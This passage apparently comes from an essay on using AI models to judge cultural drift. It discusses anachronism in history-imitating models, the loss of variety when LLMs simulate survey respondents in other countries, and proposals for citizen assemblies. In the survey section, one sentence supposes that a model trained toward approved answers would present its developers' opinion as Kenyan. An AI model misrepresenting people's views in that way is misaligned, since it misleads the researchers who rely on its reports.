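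The models that know most about the modern world imitate the past better, while the more independent one writes poorly. The better imitators also exaggerate, putting "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them and making women too pious. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models trained in the present may carry present norms into the past. After additional training on old prose, a model's output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the difference.

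Underwood and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of old books would mostly reflect published writers. Farmers and servants in 1900 may have thought quite differently about friendship.

These models have one advantage over human judges, which is that they can be tested quickly on past changes. Researchers could describe to talkie a hundred changes since 1930 whose results are now fairly clear, and count how often it rejected the good ones and the bad ones. People in B would take decades to build up a track record like that. The researchers would have to exclude any changes that had leaked into talkie's training data. If it rejected nearly everything new, people in A could ignore its answers about companions.

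### Models that answer for other countries

It is even easier to tell an ordinary chatbot to answer as a farmer in Kenya would. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes an earlier test of ten models on the values of 20 countries. The models generally took moderate positions and matched US values best. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that answers still leaned towards Western values when the prompt named another country, and varied much less than real people's answers. Predictions improved when the prompt described a person's values as well as their country.

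In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) looked for the stage of training at which this variety disappears. She gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries, with details such as age, religion and trust in others, and had the models predict each person's answers. She then divided the spread of the predicted answers by the spread of the real ones. A ratio of 1 for Nigeria, for example, means the predicted answers vary as much as those of the real Nigerian respondents.

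| Model | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Before conversational training | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After learning to follow instructions | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After further training on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The original model exaggerated disagreement about equally everywhere. The gap between Western and other countries appeared when developers trained it to follow instructions. Training it on survey answers made its individual predictions more accurate but reduced the variety again. For Nigeria, the final model kept only 11% of the real variety. Across all countries, the final model was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the most popular answer to each question.

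One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, rated from 1 for never to 10 for always. The final model answered 1 for all 1,544 people, while real Kenyans averaged 3.44. The model's answer is morally right but useless as a report of what Kenyans think. If its developers approved of companions, a model trained to give the approved answer would presumably approve of them too, and would present A's opinion as Kenyan.

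These tests covered only six questions, all in English, and one family of models lost little more variety outside the West than within it. Better training may therefore reduce the problem. But even a model that imitated Kenyans perfectly would only repeat what researchers had already learned from real Kenyans, so it would add no new evidence. It could help researchers find badly worded questions before they visit Kenya, and it would not harm people there unless researchers used it as a reason not to ask them.

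### Citizen assemblies and a transnational body

Sahoo proposes bringing real people into the decision through permanent citizen assemblies in each country, with members chosen by lot. Indigenous communities, linguistic minorities and diaspora groups would have guaranteed seats according to "their cultural stake, not their electoral weight". The assemblies' decisions about what values AI products must respect would bind regulators, subject to court review. Companies could not release a new class of cultural AI product, such as AI companions, until an assembly had considered it.

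A transnational body would sit above these, with members weighted by cultural diversity instead of wealth or skill in AI. It would watch for signs that people everywhere were losing control of their culture, and could recommend that countries jointly suspend risky products.

Sahoo doesn't explain who would decide what counts as a cultural community, or how large its stake is. Such decisions have been difficult in Finland, where the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, elect their own parliament. In 2015, Finland's highest administrative court added 93 people to the electoral roll after the Sámi Parliament had refused them. Four years later, the UN Human Rights Committee found that this had violated Sámi rights. Governments can pick agreeable members if they choose who belongs, but community leaders can use the same power to exclude dissenters. Sahoo recognises both dangers, warning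 that organised interests could capture an assembly and that asking for a community's values can freeze an identity its own members dispute. He recommends rotating the members and renewing the decisions regularly.

A more basic problem is that cultural difference is a poor guide to AI exposure. People in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI far more than Americans do, so an Emirati member would add cultural diversity to the transnational body but possibly very little independence on a question about chatbots. Members of a minority within A may speak another language at home and still use the same AI companions as everyone else. Seats for judging drift would have to depend partly on how little a group used the technology in question and on whether its past mistakes had differed from A's.

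Members could also lose their independence after taking their seats. They might ask a chatbot to summarise the evidence, or depend on experts trained by AI companies. Governments that needed cheap software might trade votes for it. Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to win the votes of small states at the International Whaling Commission, which Japan denies. A body that gave extra weight to small communities would create a similar temptation to buy their votes.

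Sahoo wants the assemblies to act before values drift, and their first decisions would also serve as dated records of what each country wanted at the time. But a permanent assembly, which would reconsider the question every 18 months, would change along with the country. After twenty years, most of its members might prefer AI companions to friends.

The measurements meant to warn them could fail in a similar way. One of Sahoo's indicators is the share of their social time that people spend with each other rather than with AI. A review would begin if this share fell by more than a set number of points within a year. Suppose the limit were two points, and the share started at 90% and fell by one and a half points every year. After twenty years it would be 60%, without ever having triggered that rule. Sahoo also provides for fixed warning levels, which would catch a slow decline, but the assemblies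 would have a say in setting them and could lower them as their tastes changed. A simple improvement would be to compare each year with the first year as well as the previous one.

Giving foreign members a binding vote would let people in B decide how people in A live. Sahoo avoids most of this problem by letting the transnational body recommend a suspension but not impose one. People in B could do the same job with even less power by giving evidence to A's assembly and getting a public answer. They would need money for travel, interpreters and lost wages, and the assembly would have to pay them the same amount whether they praised or condemned A.
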